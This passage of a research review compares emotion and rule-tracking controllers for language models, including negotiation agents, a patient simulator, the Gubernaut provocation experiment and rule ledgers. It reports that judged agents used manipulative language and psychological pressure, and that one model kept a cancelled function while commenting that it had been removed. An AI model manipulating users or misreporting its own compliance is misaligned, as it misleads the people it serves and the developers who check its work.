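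$$e_t \sim \mathbf{P}[e_{t-1}, :]$$

If the buyer is angry, for example, the table's "angry" row gives the chances that it will next be angry, sad, neutral and so on. The program then adds a line such as "You feel [angry]" to the prompt. To find good tables, the researchers tested a population of them in negotiations, kept the most successful, recombined and altered the rest, and repeated this for five generations.

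The tests covered 20 products and all nine buyer-seller pairings of GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. In every pairing, the evolved buyers saved more money than buyers with no emotional instruction or with one fixed emotion, and they nearly always reached a deal. Fixed anger or disgust often got a better price than no emotion, but negative emotions also made negotiations more likely to break down.

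This evidence comes from the negotiation's results rather than the controller's own variable, which clearly improves on Subaharan's test. But the rule above has no term for what the seller said. The buyer's next emotion depends on its last one, so the controller has a state but no sensor, like the program that repeats the system prompt every five turns. Its success therefore can't show that tracking the other side's mood helps.

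Tuning may also explain much of the advantage. The evolved buyers saved only 11.4% after one generation but 41.7% after five. They had a stored emotion at both points, so storing one does not by itself explain the larger saving. The researchers evolved the tables against the same sellers they used in the final test, whereas the fixed emotions were plain labels. A fairer comparison would use a fixed instruction chosen by an equally long search.

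Long and colleagues also varied how randomly the emotions changed. The most rigid buyers saved 18.1% and took 7.1 turns, while the most volatile saved 41.5% and took 10.3 turns. As a compromise, the researchers prefer a middle setting, which saved 36.7% in 7.5 turns. Volatility that helps in haggling could be unpleasant in a support chat, where a customer has no reason to put up with an assistant whose mood keeps changing.

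### Four negative emotions in five turns

Other negotiating agents do track the other side's emotions. *EQ-Negotiator* (Liu, Long and Brintrup, 2025) describes a debt collector's agent that normally reacts to the client's latest emotion but switches to a different method when at least four of the client's last five emotions were negative. The researchers wanted the agent to answer prolonged bad temper with measured displeasure instead of continued appeasement. They showed how the agent's emotions changed over a dialogue, but not whether it collected more debts.

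*EQ-Negotiator* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper under the same main title, did measure results. Its normal method is memoryless. It looks up the debtor's emotion in a table of payoffs and picks the creditor's best response, which for an angry debtor is always neutrality or surprise. After four negative emotions in five turns, a hidden Markov model takes over. It keeps a probability for each of four modes, such as cooperative and confrontational, updates these probabilities after every exchange, and picks the creditor's emotion with the best expected result.

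Suppose the program labels the first four messages in the refund quarrel as anger. The hidden Markov model, which is meant for persistent negativity, takes over after the fourth. It also chooses the response to the apology in the fifth message, even if the program correctly labels the apology as neutral, because four of the last five messages are still negative. The agent can't return to its normal method until the sixth message. The hidden Markov model might still choose a friendly emotion, but the example shows that a record can be out of date at the turn where the developer most wants a change.

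The agent helped small models most. With an ordinary debtor, Llama-7B's success rate rose from 40% to 70%, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 95% to 100%. With angry debtors, the closest case to provocation, DeepSeek-7B's success rate stayed at 75%, and GPT-4o-mini's stayed at 100%, where it had no room to improve. With the agent, both models got angry debtors to agree to somewhat faster repayment, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

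Long and colleagues also had GPT-5 judge the agents' conduct. It counted fewer cases of manipulative language, false empathy, rigid bargaining and psychological pressure in both models when they used the new agent. Psychological pressure fell from 0.35 to 0.20 cases per negotiation for GPT-4o-mini and from 1.00 to 0.85 for DeepSeek-7B. Subaharan's experiment has no such judgements of what the model wrote. However, Long and colleagues compared the new agent only with a model that had no emotional guidance. They didn't test a fixed instruction or the payoff table on its own, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the memory.

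### A comparison with a fixed prompt

*EmoMAS* (Long, Liu and Xu, 2026) filled most of that gap. Its controller combines recommendations from three sources: the payoff table, a program that learns from rewards which emotions work, and a language model that assesses which emotion would be plausible given the history. The controller gives more weight to the sources that have been most reliable so far.

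The rival conditions included a model with no emotional guidance, a model whose prompt guided its choice of emotion, and the payoff table alone. The four settings were debt collection, scheduling surgery, a rescue robot talking to disaster victims, and a home robot getting a student to go to bed. The following percentages of negotiations ended in agreement, with 100 scenarios per setting:

| Setting and model | No guidance | Emotion prompt | Payoff table | EmoMAS |
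|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, GPT-4o-mini | 90 | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| Debt, Qwen-7B | 85 | 80 | 70 | 90 |
| Surgery, GPT-4o-mini | 86 | 77 | 45 | 84 |
| Surgery, Qwen-7B | 68 | 69 | 75 | 75 |
| Rescue, GPT-4o-mini | 25 | 26 | 65 | 65 |
| Rescue, Qwen-7B | 45 | 42 | 52 | 60 |
| Bedtime, GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 75 | 55 | 75 |
| Bedtime, Qwen-7B | 36 | 45 | 40 | 60 |

EmoMAS beat the emotion prompt in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other. Four of the seven gaps are 10 points or less, and any one of them could be luck, but the overall pattern favours the controller. The gap was 39 points with GPT-4o-mini in the rescue setting. The payoff table reached agreement just as often there, but on much worse terms. EmoMAS's terms were only slightly better than the emotion prompt's (26.7 against 22.7 on the researchers' scale), and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely.

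This is the best evidence in the negotiation work that an elaborate controller can outperform a prompt, but it doesn't isolate the effect of keeping a record of the current conversation. EmoMAS also consults a second language model and learns from earlier negotiations, which aren't in the transcript. The emotion prompt might also have done better with more careful wording, since it did worse than no guidance in the surgery negotiations with GPT-4o-mini.

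Long and colleagues then tested EmoMAS against more difficult opponents. Against opponents who used pressure, EmoMAS raised agreement from 20% to 50% in surgery and from 70% to 80% at bedtime, compared with no guidance. Against threats, agreement rose from 70% to 80% in surgery but fell from 76% to 75% at bedtime. The paper doesn't report results for the emotion prompt in these tests, so they lack the comparison that matters most here, between EmoMAS and that prompt.

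GPT-5 judged conduct under pressure in the rescue setting. With GPT-4o-mini, EmoMAS scored 51.4% for manipulation, lower than the payoff table's 61.5% but higher than the 42.4% of the adviser that judged plausibility. That adviser was also the most emotionally consistent. A language model that reads the history and chooses a fitting tone may therefore behave better than a system that also pursues rewards, even if it closes fewer deals.

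### Judging a patient's replies turn by turn

*EmoPatient* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed emotional instruction with a controller and scored the replies. Its model plays a patient with advanced cancer so that doctors can practise giving bad news. In the first condition, the prompt contained only the patient's history. In the second, it also contained a fixed description of how patients might react. In the third, another language model, the Emotion Director, read the recent dialogue at every turn and gave the patient model instructions on how intense and how composed its next reply should be.

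Each conversation had 15 turns, and GPT-5-mini rated the patient from 1 to 5 on four emotional reactions. These are the ratings for two of them:

| Model | Shock, fixed description | Shock, Director | Breakdown, fixed description | Breakdown, Director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 | 4.65 | 2.32 | 3.55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.03 | 3.70 | 2.72 | 3.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.28 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 4.61 |
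| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.37 | 4.22 | 4.05 | 4.71 |

The Director made a large difference to the small Qwen model and to GPT-4o-mini. With Claude and Gemini, the fixed description did as well as the Director or slightly better on shock, but the Director still did better on breakdown. This fits the debt negotiations, where the weakest models gained most. A single instruction may be enough for a stronger model, while a weaker one needs it repeated at every turn.

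The Director mostly works from dialogue that the patient model also receives, and the program doesn't smooth the Director's estimates with a formula. The Director's advantage is therefore evidence that a fresh instruction can help even when it contains little or no new information, but not that a stored emotional score helps. Repeating the user's requests similarly helped GPT-4o in Laban and Hayashi's experiment.

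The rating scale also favours the Director. A 5 means that an emotion dominates the reply, so a controller that prompts for greater intensity will tend to score higher whether or not real patients react so strongly. No palliative care clinicians rated the conversations. The developer of the refund assistant would want a scale that gives low scores to heated replies during the insults and high scores to warm replies after the apology.

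## A controller built for provocation: the Gubernaut experiment

In July 2026, Sharma published a test that resembles the refund quarrel more closely than any of the negotiation or patient studies. Scripted users attacked four recent models for several turns, and in two of the scripts the user then made peace. Language models judged how heated each reply was, so the evidence, unlike Subaharan's, covers what the tested models wrote.

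### From a message to a posture

Gubernaut's appraiser rates each incoming message for valence, $v$, and intensity, $I$, which runs from 0 to 1. The appraiser is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Sharma used it with all four models under test so that differences between them couldn't come from using different appraisers. Ordinary code computes a third number, which measures how repetitive the input is.

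The controller receives these three numbers and no text. It contains no language model, so the same series of numbers always gives the same result. It updates its state and returns a posture, which consists of an instruction of roughly a hundred tokens and a limit on the sampling temperature. The model under test then writes its reply using the posture and the user's words.

While the user is civil, the controller selects a calm default posture. If the user becomes hostile, it switches to an inhibiting posture meant to hold back a heated reply. Once the hostility ends, it selects a recovery posture that prompts the model to engage afresh. Sharma added the recovery posture during development, after a version without it failed.

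### How arousal builds up and fades

The number that the controller carries from turn to turn is arousal, $a$, which lies between 0 and 1. At each turn, the controller first works out how provoking the latest message is:

$$P_t = I_t \cdot \max(0, -v_t)$$

A friendly message has a positive valence, so its $P$ is zero however intense it is. The controller then updates arousal:

$$a_t = \mathrm{clip}(a_{t-1} + gP_t - d)$$

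The gain $g$ sets how much a provoking message adds, and the decay $d$ is subtracted at every turn. "Clip" means that results below 0 become 0 and results above 1 become 1.

The averaging rule in the refund quarrel could never raise the stored value above the highest score so far. Gubernaut's rule adds the scores up instead, so arousal keeps climbing for as long as a strong attack lasts, up to a maximum of 1.

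Sharma hasn't released the values of $g$ and $d$, so this example uses invented ones, $g = 0.2$ and $d = 0.07$. The user attacks four times at $I = 0.8$ and $v = -0.9$, then apologises three times at $I = 0.6$ and $v = +0.5$. Each attack has $P = 0.72$ and raises arousal by $0.2 \times 0.72 - 0.07 = 0.074$. Each apology lowers it by 0.07.

| Message | Arousal | Arousal if $P$ were just $I$ |
|---|---|---|
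| Attack 1 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Attack 2 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Attack 3 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Attack 4 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Apology 1 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Apology 2 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Apology 3 | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The right-hand column follows the first version of the controller, which used intensity alone. A sincere apology is an emotional message, so it adds $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$, and arousal keeps rising while the user apologises. The same thing happened in Sharma's first recorded failure. Sharma then added valence to the formula and tested it on a new script with differently worded apologies, to avoid tailoring the fix to the original test. Arousal fell at every conciliatory turn.

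With these constants, only a message with a $P$ above 0.35 raises arousal, so a customer could be mildly rude for fifty turns without raising it. A developer may want this.

Recovery also takes longer after a longer attack, which is less welcome. Suppose the controller kept the inhibiting posture whenever arousal was at least 0.05, a threshold low enough for a single attack to trigger it. The user would need four apologies to bring arousal below the threshold after four attacks, eight after eight, and twelve after twelve. The refund assistant's developer wants it to help fully at the first apology, even though an abusive customer may have earned some caution. A number that falls by a fixed amount each turn can't provide that. The recovery posture is meant to avoid this kind of problem.

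### Four models that also served as judges

The experiment tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. Each model answered the same messages in two arms: a regulated arm with the full Gubernaut system, and a baseline arm with a plain assistant prompt, the model's standard temperature and no controller. The baseline is therefore a fixed instruction, though not one written with hostile users in mind.

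Sharma used two sets of messages. One consists of 17 single messages: 12 provocations, 2 attempts to bait the model into talking about itself, and 3 neutral controls. Each model answered each of them three times per arm. The other set consists of five scripts of ten turns, which each model went through once per arm:

- an attack on the model's competence
- gaslighting, in which the user insists on a false version of events
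- flattery that turns into contempt
- provocation at turns 4 to 7, followed by peacemaking at turns 8 to 10
- a repeat of the provocation and peacemaking, with the peacemaking reworded

That gave 202 replies per model. All four models then scored every reply, including their own, from 1 (calm and directed at the evidence) to 5 (highly reactive). Each judge scored each reply three times, and Sharma took the median. Before the run, Sharma committed in writing to a criterion that required the regulated arm to be calmer for all 16 combinations of replying model and judge.

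### Calmer in 15 of 16 combinations

The table gives the average drop in reactivity on the 17 single messages, calculated as the baseline score minus the regulated score. A positive number means the regulated replies were calmer.

| Replying model | Judge: Opus 4.8 | Judge: Gemini 3.5 Flash | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: Grok 4.3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.80 | 1.71 | 1.27 | 1.12 | 1.48 |
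| Opus 4.8 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | −0.04 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The criterion failed in one cell, where Gemini judged GPT-5.5's replies and found the two arms practically equal. Sharma prominently reports this result as a failure of the criterion.

For each cell, Sharma divided the average difference by its standard error:

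$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s/\sqrt{17}}$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average of the 17 differences and $s$ is their standard deviation. When Opus judged itself, the average was 0.59 and $s$ was about 0.58, which gives a $t$ of 4.2. With 17 messages, a $t$ above about 2.1 is significant at the 5% level, and 13 of the 16 cells reached that. Eleven would still be significant after correcting for the 16 tests. A second test, which uses only the ranking of the differences, gave a different result for one cell, GPT-5.5 as judged by Opus.

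Four judges score the same replies in each row, so the 16 cells are not independent experiments. The rows are better evidence, and they show that three models became clearly calmer with Gubernaut on these messages, while a fourth changed little if at all.

The judges didn't always agree. Opus and Gemini gave scores within a point of each other 99.9% of the time, but GPT-5.5 and Grok did so 72.4% of the time, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.41. Scoring within a point of another judge isn't hard on a five-point scale where many replies score 1 or 2. But all four judges rated Gemini, Opus and Grok calmer with the controller, so the effect doesn't depend on a single judge. The models also didn't obviously favour their own replies. For example, Grok's scores for its own replies improved less than the other judges' scores for those replies. Sharma hasn't yet had people score the replies.

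### Calm models had less to gain

Gubernaut helped most with the models that had the highest baseline reactivity. On the provoked turns of the scripts, baseline reactivity was 2.67 for Gemini, 2.13 for Opus, 1.50 for Grok and 1.46 for GPT-5.5, and the gains on the single messages follow the same order. Sharma calls this a headroom gradient. No reply can score below 1, so a model that averages 1.46 could improve by at most 0.46.

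The most useful finding for a developer is probably that some models hardly react to insults, so it may be worth running a few hostile conversations with an ordinary system prompt before building a controller. Sharma accepts that the controller's effect on a calm model is close to the noise in the judging, and expects it to be more useful with smaller or open-weight models.

Headroom can't fully explain the difference, though, because Grok's baseline was only 0.04 points above GPT-5.5's, yet Grok gained almost five times as much. The baselines come from the scripts and the gains from the single messages, and Grok's replies to the single messages may have been more heated. GPT-5.5 may also have responded less to the posture.

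Another reason Sharma gives is that GPT-5.5 rejects temperature settings, so the controller could act on it only through the instruction. This explains little about GPT-5.5, though, because the same was probably true of Opus 4.8, which still became 0.61 points calmer.

With only four models, the gradient is a pattern and not an established law, as Sharma also says.

### What happened over ten turns

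All of the significant results come from single-message tests. The controller had no earlier attack to store in those tests, so arousal built up over several turns could not have calmed the replies. A memoryless controller that chose the same posture for the same message would have produced the same result.

The record could matter only in the ten-turn scripts. Replies within a conversation depend on each other, because a model that replies angrily at turn 4 is more likely to do so again at turn 5. Counting 50 turns as 50 separate observations would overstate the evidence, so Sharma averaged the scores within each script and tested the five averages. The regulated arm was significantly calmer for GPT-5.5 (by 0.22 points), Opus (0.42) and Gemini (1.06). For Grok, all four judges rated the regulated arm calmer, by 0.12 to 0.38 points.

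The first three figures are higher than Sharma's judge-by-judge figures, which average about 0.13, 0.27 and 0.88. The two calculations may cover different turns or combine the judges differently. The direction is the same in both, but there are only five scripts, and two of them are nearly identical.

Scores with and without the controller differed most under direct attack. On the provoked turns of the two peacemaking scripts, Gemini averaged 3.63 to 3.75 without the controller and 1.00, the lowest possible score, with it. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.38 to 1.50 without it and 1.13 to 1.25 with it.

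Gemini's gap on those turns, about 2.7 points, is much wider than its average gain of 1.48 on the single messages. Excluding the three neutral messages, on which both arms were calm, raises that average only to about 1.8. So a longer attack may well increase the controller's benefit. That would favour controlling the model throughout a quarrel, but it isn't evidence that the stored number helps. The baseline may simply have got worse because its own heated replies stayed in the transcript, as happened with Gemma in the study by Soligo and colleagues. A memoryless controller would also have prompted the model to show restraint at each of those hostile turns, and might have prevented the same escalation.

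### After the user makes peace

Sharma puts most weight on recovery. Across the three peacemaking turns, arousal fell from 0.293 to 0.142 for GPT-5.5, from 0.329 to 0.187 for Opus and from 0.345 to 0.207 for Gemini. Grok's run followed the same rise and fall. Sharma describes this as a signature that replicated in all four model families.

The four falling curves are a weak replication because they come from nearly the same calculation. In every run, the same appraiser scored the same scripted messages and the same formula added up the scores. Once the messages turn friendly, $P$ is zero and the formula subtracts $d$ at each turn, whichever model is writing the replies.

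They weren't quite identical, which Sharma attributes to the appraiser's reading of each model's conversational context. If the appraiser receives some of that context as well as the latest message, the model's replies may slightly influence the score.

Sharma also reports full recovery by turn 8, the first peacemaking turn, although arousal was still about 0.3 rather than zero. If "recovery" means that the controller had already left the inhibiting posture, the latest message must have counted for more than the stored arousal value. In a practice run, a single hostile message triggered inhibition, though it can't have raised arousal nearly as far as four did.

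In the regulated arm, the judges' median score for the replies was at most 2 on every peacemaking turn, and the only 2 went to one of Opus's replies. These are good results, but low scores don't prove recovery, because the scale runs from calm to reactive and a polite but chilly answer to an apology could also score 1. Gemini's regulated replies already averaged 1.00 during the attack, so they had nothing to recover from on this scale, and we can't tell from the scores whether they became any warmer.

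Sharma's account of recovery gives the regulated arm's scores but not the baseline arm's scores on the same turns. If Gemini's baseline scores dropped from 3.7 to about 1 as soon as the user made peace, the model could recover without a controller. The case for some kind of intervention would be much stronger if they stayed near 3. Sharma has published the judges' scores for both arms, so anyone could make this comparison without rerunning a model.

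### Talking about itself instead of the question

The judges also rated how much each reply talked about the model instead of the matter at hand. A support assistant that answers "You are useless" with a paragraph about how hard it tries would score badly. The regulated arm did better in 15 of the 16 cells and tied in the other. The average improvement was 1.16 points for Gemini, 0.59 for Opus, 0.43 for Grok and 0.08 for GPT-5.5.

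The script that moves from flattery to contempt gave a less uniform result. Sharma compared self-reference early and late in the conversation, and the table gives the increase:

| Model | With the controller | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.17 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.42 | 1.33 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.25 | 0.58 |

Opus drifted further into talking about itself with the controller than without it. Claude models had done the same in the practice stage, so Sharma suspects this is a trait of that model family. That may be right, but each figure comes from one conversation per arm, and a second run could change the order. Another experiment could test whether the document Gubernaut supplies about the model's identity contributes to the drift, since it might encourage some models to discuss themselves.

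### Five recorded failures

Sharma lists five failures and the response to each:

| What went wrong | What Sharma did |
|---|---|
| Arousal rose while the user apologised | Added valence to the formula |
| Arousal fell after the apology, but the model's behaviour didn't recover | Added the recovery posture |
| The recovery posture came on in the middle of an attack | Allowed it only when the latest message isn't hostile |
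| The test program failed to pass valence to the controller, and the practice run passed anyway | Corrected the program and repeated the run |
| Gemini, as judge, found GPT-5.5 no calmer with the controller | Left the result in the record |

The stored number came down as designed, but the replies still showed traces of the quarrel. Sharma calls this scar tissue, and it is directly relevant to the refund customer's fifth message. Other evidence that a model can stay guarded after an apology is mostly anecdotal, so the observation is valuable, even though it comes from the development stage and Sharma does not report how often it happened.

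Lower arousal restored the model's openness only when the controller also told the model to start afresh. A developer could put much the same instruction in a fixed prompt: "If the user apologises after a quarrel, engage as though it had not happened." The controller might still choose the moment better, since it sends the instruction only when it applies and the model doesn't have to detect the condition. But this requires very little memory. After the repair that stopped the recovery posture from coming on during an attack, the controller needs only a record that it was recently inhibiting the model and a check that the latest message isn't hostile.

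### A test that passed with the sensor disconnected

The missing valence is the most revealing failure. Without it, the controller calculated $P = 0$ for every message in the practice run, so arousal never rose and the inhibiting posture never turned on. Yet the results on the single messages still met Sharma's standard.

Sharma attributes the run's passing score to an "ambient architecture effect". Even at rest, Gubernaut gives the model a calm default posture, a description of itself and a lower temperature, and those were enough to pass. Sharma calls this effect real but different from regulation.

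The faulty run accidentally came close to testing a fixed instruction. The system gave the model calming text that didn't depend on the user's hostility, and the model was calm enough to pass. This shows that the regulated arm can get a good result without tracking hostility. The run used development models and single messages, so it doesn't establish how well such text would work over ten turns.

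After the correction, the controller inhibited the model on all 42 replies where Sharma expected it to, and stayed in the default posture on all 9 neutral ones. So the sensor was working in the main experiment. But the regulated arm there also included the calm default posture, the self-description and the temperature limit, which the baseline lacked, so an unknown share of each model's gain may come from them. To measure that share, Sharma would have to repeat the faulty run on purpose with the four main models, or replace the controller with a fixed text.

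### The arm that Sharma left for later

Sharma's priority for the next experiment is a third arm, in which the model would go through the same ten-turn scripts with a fixed message along the lines of "stay calm and evidence-directed under pressure", but no controller or recovery posture. Sharma predicts that the fixed prompt will fail, either because the provocation gradually overwhelms it or because it keeps the model flat throughout, so that the model can't respond warmly when the user makes peace.

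Sharma gives two reasons for attributing the results to a closed loop: the controller is deterministic, and the recovery curve appeared with all four models. Both reasons concern arousal inside the controller, so they show that the program works as Sharma designed it. But a fixed prompt might still produce the same replies, since the model can respond to an apology in the transcript.

GPT-5.5's results cast doubt on the first half of the prediction for at least some models. Its baseline replies averaged no more than 1.50 on the provoked turns of the peacemaking scripts, even though its prompt didn't ask it to stay calm. Adding that request would have to make the replies considerably worse to show that provocation had overwhelmed the prompt.

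Research on Gemma also supports the prediction. *Gemma Gets Help*, a forum post that extends the rejection experiment by Soligo and colleagues to 20 turns, describes attempts to calm the model without training it. The researchers placed an invented calm conversation earlier in its context and were surprised that this didn't reduce its frustration. They also report that it introduced new kinds of failure. An invented conversation differs from a system prompt, and the calming passage that Soligo and colleagues wrote did roughly halve Gemma's average score. Still, developers can't assume that calm text in the context will always calm the model.

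Judging by the faulty practice run, a fixed instruction would probably keep the four models in Sharma's experiment fairly calm during the attack. The second half of the prediction, about warmth after an apology, is harder to guess. "Stay calm under pressure" doesn't cover what to do when the pressure stops, so the planned arm might fail there. A fixed instruction that also covered apologies would be a stronger comparison, and Sharma's reactivity scale would need a second scale alongside it to measure warmth.

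### Who can check the result

Sharma is the sole author and the founder of Gubernaut Research, which offers a free program called Gubernaut 1.0. The program sits between an agent and its model, and stops the agent when it gets caught in a costly loop. The organisation claims that this cuts the cost of such a loop to between 4.1% and 20.2% of what it would otherwise be. The program doesn't deal with replies to insults, but it is built on the same idea as the provocation experiment, which Sharma designed, ran and interpreted. The organisation's page opens with the claim that training-time alignment "does not hold at runtime under adversarial pressure", which is hard to reconcile with how calm GPT-5.5 stayed without a controller.

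However, Sharma has been unusually open about what went wrong. Gubernaut Research invites others to repeat the analysis and says a conflicting result would be more useful to it than a confirming one. The models' replies, all the judges' scores and the scripts that turn them into the published figures are public. Sharma also recorded a digital fingerprint of each transcript when the model produced it, so later changes can be detected.

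Sharma has not published the wording of the postures, the controller's constants, the judges' scoring instructions or the hostile messages. The messages are withheld to keep them out of training data. Outsiders can recalculate the results, but a new judge would have to score each reply without seeing the insult that prompted it. The unpublished postures are an even bigger obstacle to testing a fixed prompt. A fair comparison should give the model similar advice in both arms and vary only whether a controller chooses when to give it, but only Sharma can write a fixed prompt that matches the postures.

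For now, the exact comparison depends on Sharma, who says it would take the least work of any run in the programme because the test program already exists. In August 2026 the Gubernaut Research page repeated the original results but listed none for the fixed instruction. As of early December, no one appears to have published any.

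## Controllers that keep a list of the rules in force

A short program can check whether a reply contains a comma, whereas Sharma's judges sometimes disagreed about how heated a reply was. Some researchers have therefore studied conversations in which the user sets rules about format or code and changes them along the way. The controller's state is a ledger, a list of the rules in force that a program keeps outside the model and sends to the model at each turn. The users in these experiments never insult the model, but they change what they want partway through, as the refund customer does when he apologises, so the model has to stop doing something that was right a few messages earlier.

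### One letter, four messages

Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, sort the rules in a conversation into two lists. Active rules are those the model should obey now, and withdrawn rules are those the user has cancelled or replaced. Suppose the refund customer is drafting his appeal with the assistant:

| Message | Change | Active rules | Withdrawn rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Draft my appeal. At most 80 words and no commas." | adds two rules | 80 words, no commas | none |
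| 2. "Put it in exactly three bullet points." | adds a rule | 80 words, no commas, three bullets | none |
| 3. "Make that 50 words at most." | amends a rule | 50 words, no commas, three bullets | 80 words |
| 4. "Commas are fine after all. Say that I missed a funeral." | revokes a rule | 50 words, three bullets | 80 words, no commas |

Persistence is the share of active rules that a reply satisfies. If the fourth reply has 45 words in two bullet points, it satisfies one of the two active rules, so its persistence is 0.5.

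Relapse is the share of withdrawn rules that a reply still obeys. The old 80-word limit doesn't count, because any reply that keeps to 50 words also keeps to 80. That leaves the comma rule, so a fourth reply without commas has a relapse of 1. A conversation succeeds only if every reply obeys all the active rules and shows no relapse.

A reply can also lack commas by accident. To allow for this, Varshney and Yadav had the model answer the same requests without any rules, and counted a type of rule towards relapse only if at most 10% of those answers satisfied it. This excluded bans on a particular word, which about 94% of the answers satisfied by chance. Some replies probably still lack commas by accident, since a 45-word reply has fewer places for a comma than an unrestricted one.

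### Who should keep the list

Varshney and Yadav mainly tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that is now old. Their scripted conversations had four to eight user messages and at most three active rules. In half of them, the user made an unrelated request and then returned to the task.

In plain chat, with no ledger, persistence fell from 0.887 at the first turn to 0.653 at the eighth. Relapse stayed between 0.09 and 0.13, and 27.5% of the 240 conversations succeeded.

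A conversation that starts with one or two rules can gain more as it goes on, so the fall in persistence may be due to the number of rules rather than length. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, varied the two separately for 14 mostly recent models. They found no detectable effect of length between four and ten turns, but most models' pass rate with three rules was only about a third of their rate with one. However, a strong model wrote the earlier replies, so the tested models didn't have to work with their own mistakes in the transcript. Length may also matter more over longer conversations, since *SEQUOR* (2026) reports that accuracy fell over 50 turns even when the user never changed the initial rules.

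Varshney and Yadav then used a fixed instruction in the system prompt to make the model begin each reply by listing the active and withdrawn rules. For this model, all three measures worsened. Persistence fell by 0.21, to 0.587, relapse rose from 0.109 to 0.162, and only 8.8% of conversations succeeded.

The model's lists were correct 0.3% of the time. It left out rules, confused one type of rule with another, invented rules based on the subject of the task, and always left the list of withdrawn rules empty. Since it wrote each answer straight after a faulty list, it may have followed the list instead of the user's instructions.

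A list kept by a program worked much better. In a test of 300 conversations, the program inserted the correct active rules before every user message. Success rose from 29.0% to 39.0% and persistence from 0.799 to 0.877, even though the transcript already contained all of those rules.

This is fairly direct evidence that a stored record can help a small model. A memoryless controller couldn't have written the ledger, because bullet points and the word limit don't come up in the customer's fourth message. However, the program took the rules from the script that generated the conversation, so its ledger was always right. A real controller would have to work out the rules from the user's words and would sometimes get them wrong. The fixed instruction was also demanding, since it required a list in a strict data format. Varshney and Yadav didn't test a simpler instruction, such as "check the user's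 earlier requests before you answer".

### Telling the model what no longer applies

The ledger did not reduce relapse. The rate was 0.148 with the ledger and 0.130 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Varshney and Yadav also tested a version that also listed the withdrawn rules, under the heading "do not follow". Persistence was about the same as with the plain ledger, but relapse rose to 0.380, nearly three times the rate in plain chat.

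They attribute this to priming, meaning that any mention of a rule, even to cancel it, makes the model more likely to follow it. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) partly supports this explanation. It reports that telling a model not to mention something made that thing more available to the model immediately afterwards, and that longer distracting text strengthened the effect.

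In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B questions with one-word answers, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use the obvious word. The instruction raised that word's probability in 27% of the cases where the model used the word anyway, and in 13% of the cases where it didn't. So the instruction sometimes primes the word it forbids, but in most failures it was too weak.

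The wording of the ledger may also have contributed. Several of the rules were prohibitions, so the list of withdrawn rules could amount to an instruction not to follow "no commas", a double negative that a small model could easily misread.

### A ledger that replaces the conversation

*Dead text or binding clause?* (Zhu, 2026) studies the same failure in programming and introduces a ledger, ReBIND, that handles withdrawn rules differently. In Zhu's scripts, a user asks for a piece of code and then adds requirements, each for one more empty helper function with a name such as `audit_log`. Later the user cancels one of these requirements. The functions do nothing, so a model has little reason to write one unless something in the conversation prompts it. This makes an accidental relapse much less likely than with commas.

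To measure how much a rule influences the model, Zhu compares the code it writes with and without that rule:

$$B_C = \Pr(\text{pass} \mid S) - \Pr(\text{pass} \mid S \ominus C)$$

Here $S$ is the full set of instructions, and $S \ominus C$ is the same text with rule $C$ replaced by neutral filler of equal length. "Pass" means a program finds the required behaviour in the code. If the model defines `audit_log` in 95% of samples with the rule and 5% without it, then $B_C$ is 0.90. If the model ignores the rule, or would have behaved as required without it, $B_C$ is about zero.

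The test for a withdrawn rule is whether the function still appears when no active rule requires it. Zhu's repeated sampling also gave warning of these relapses. When it compared a conversation that later relapsed with one that didn't, it assigned the first a higher risk about 90% of the time, but it used about 15 times as many tokens as solving the task.

With Qwen3-8B, relapse depended heavily on how many of these requirements the user had added:

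| When the user cancelled the requirement | 2 added | 5 added | 8 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.7% | 10.5% | 30.4% |
| After unrelated messages | 1.1% | 23.8% | 40.3% |

Relapse already occurred at the turn when the user cancelled the requirement, and it didn't detectably increase over the following turns. In some cases, the model defined the cancelled function and wrote in a comment next to it that the function had been removed. A developer therefore can't rely on asking a model whether it has dropped a rule.

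ReBIND's ledger keeps an entry for every requirement and marks the cancelled ones. Before the model writes its code, the program compiles the active requirements into a new numbered list. It sends the model this list instead of the conversation, so the model never receives the cancelled requirements. With the compiled list, Zhu recorded no relapses in 2,968 runs.

Varshney and Yadav's ledger may have failed to reduce relapse because the withdrawn rule was still in the transcript. Their program added a correct list, whereas Zhu's removed the rule. The models and tasks also differed, so this is only a likely explanation. If it is right, Zhu's program helped because it deleted text, which no fixed instruction can do.

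With the compiled list, each finished task took 1.49 times as many tokens. In one comparison, a parser couldn't read the code in 6.0% of runs with the list, against 0.2% with the plain conversation, and the code also scored slightly worse.

Another of Zhu's comparisons separates what the ledger records from how the program uses it. Three versions of the system had the same token budget and number of attempts:

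| Version | Relapse |
|---|---|
| Checks the code and retries, but doesn't know which rules the user cancelled | 25.0% |
| Checks the code against the ledger and retries | 2.5% |
| Sends the compiled list | 0% |

Most of the benefit came from having a correct record of what the user had cancelled and checking the finished code against it. A more elaborate controller that picked a different repair for each kind of violation did no better than simply retrying.

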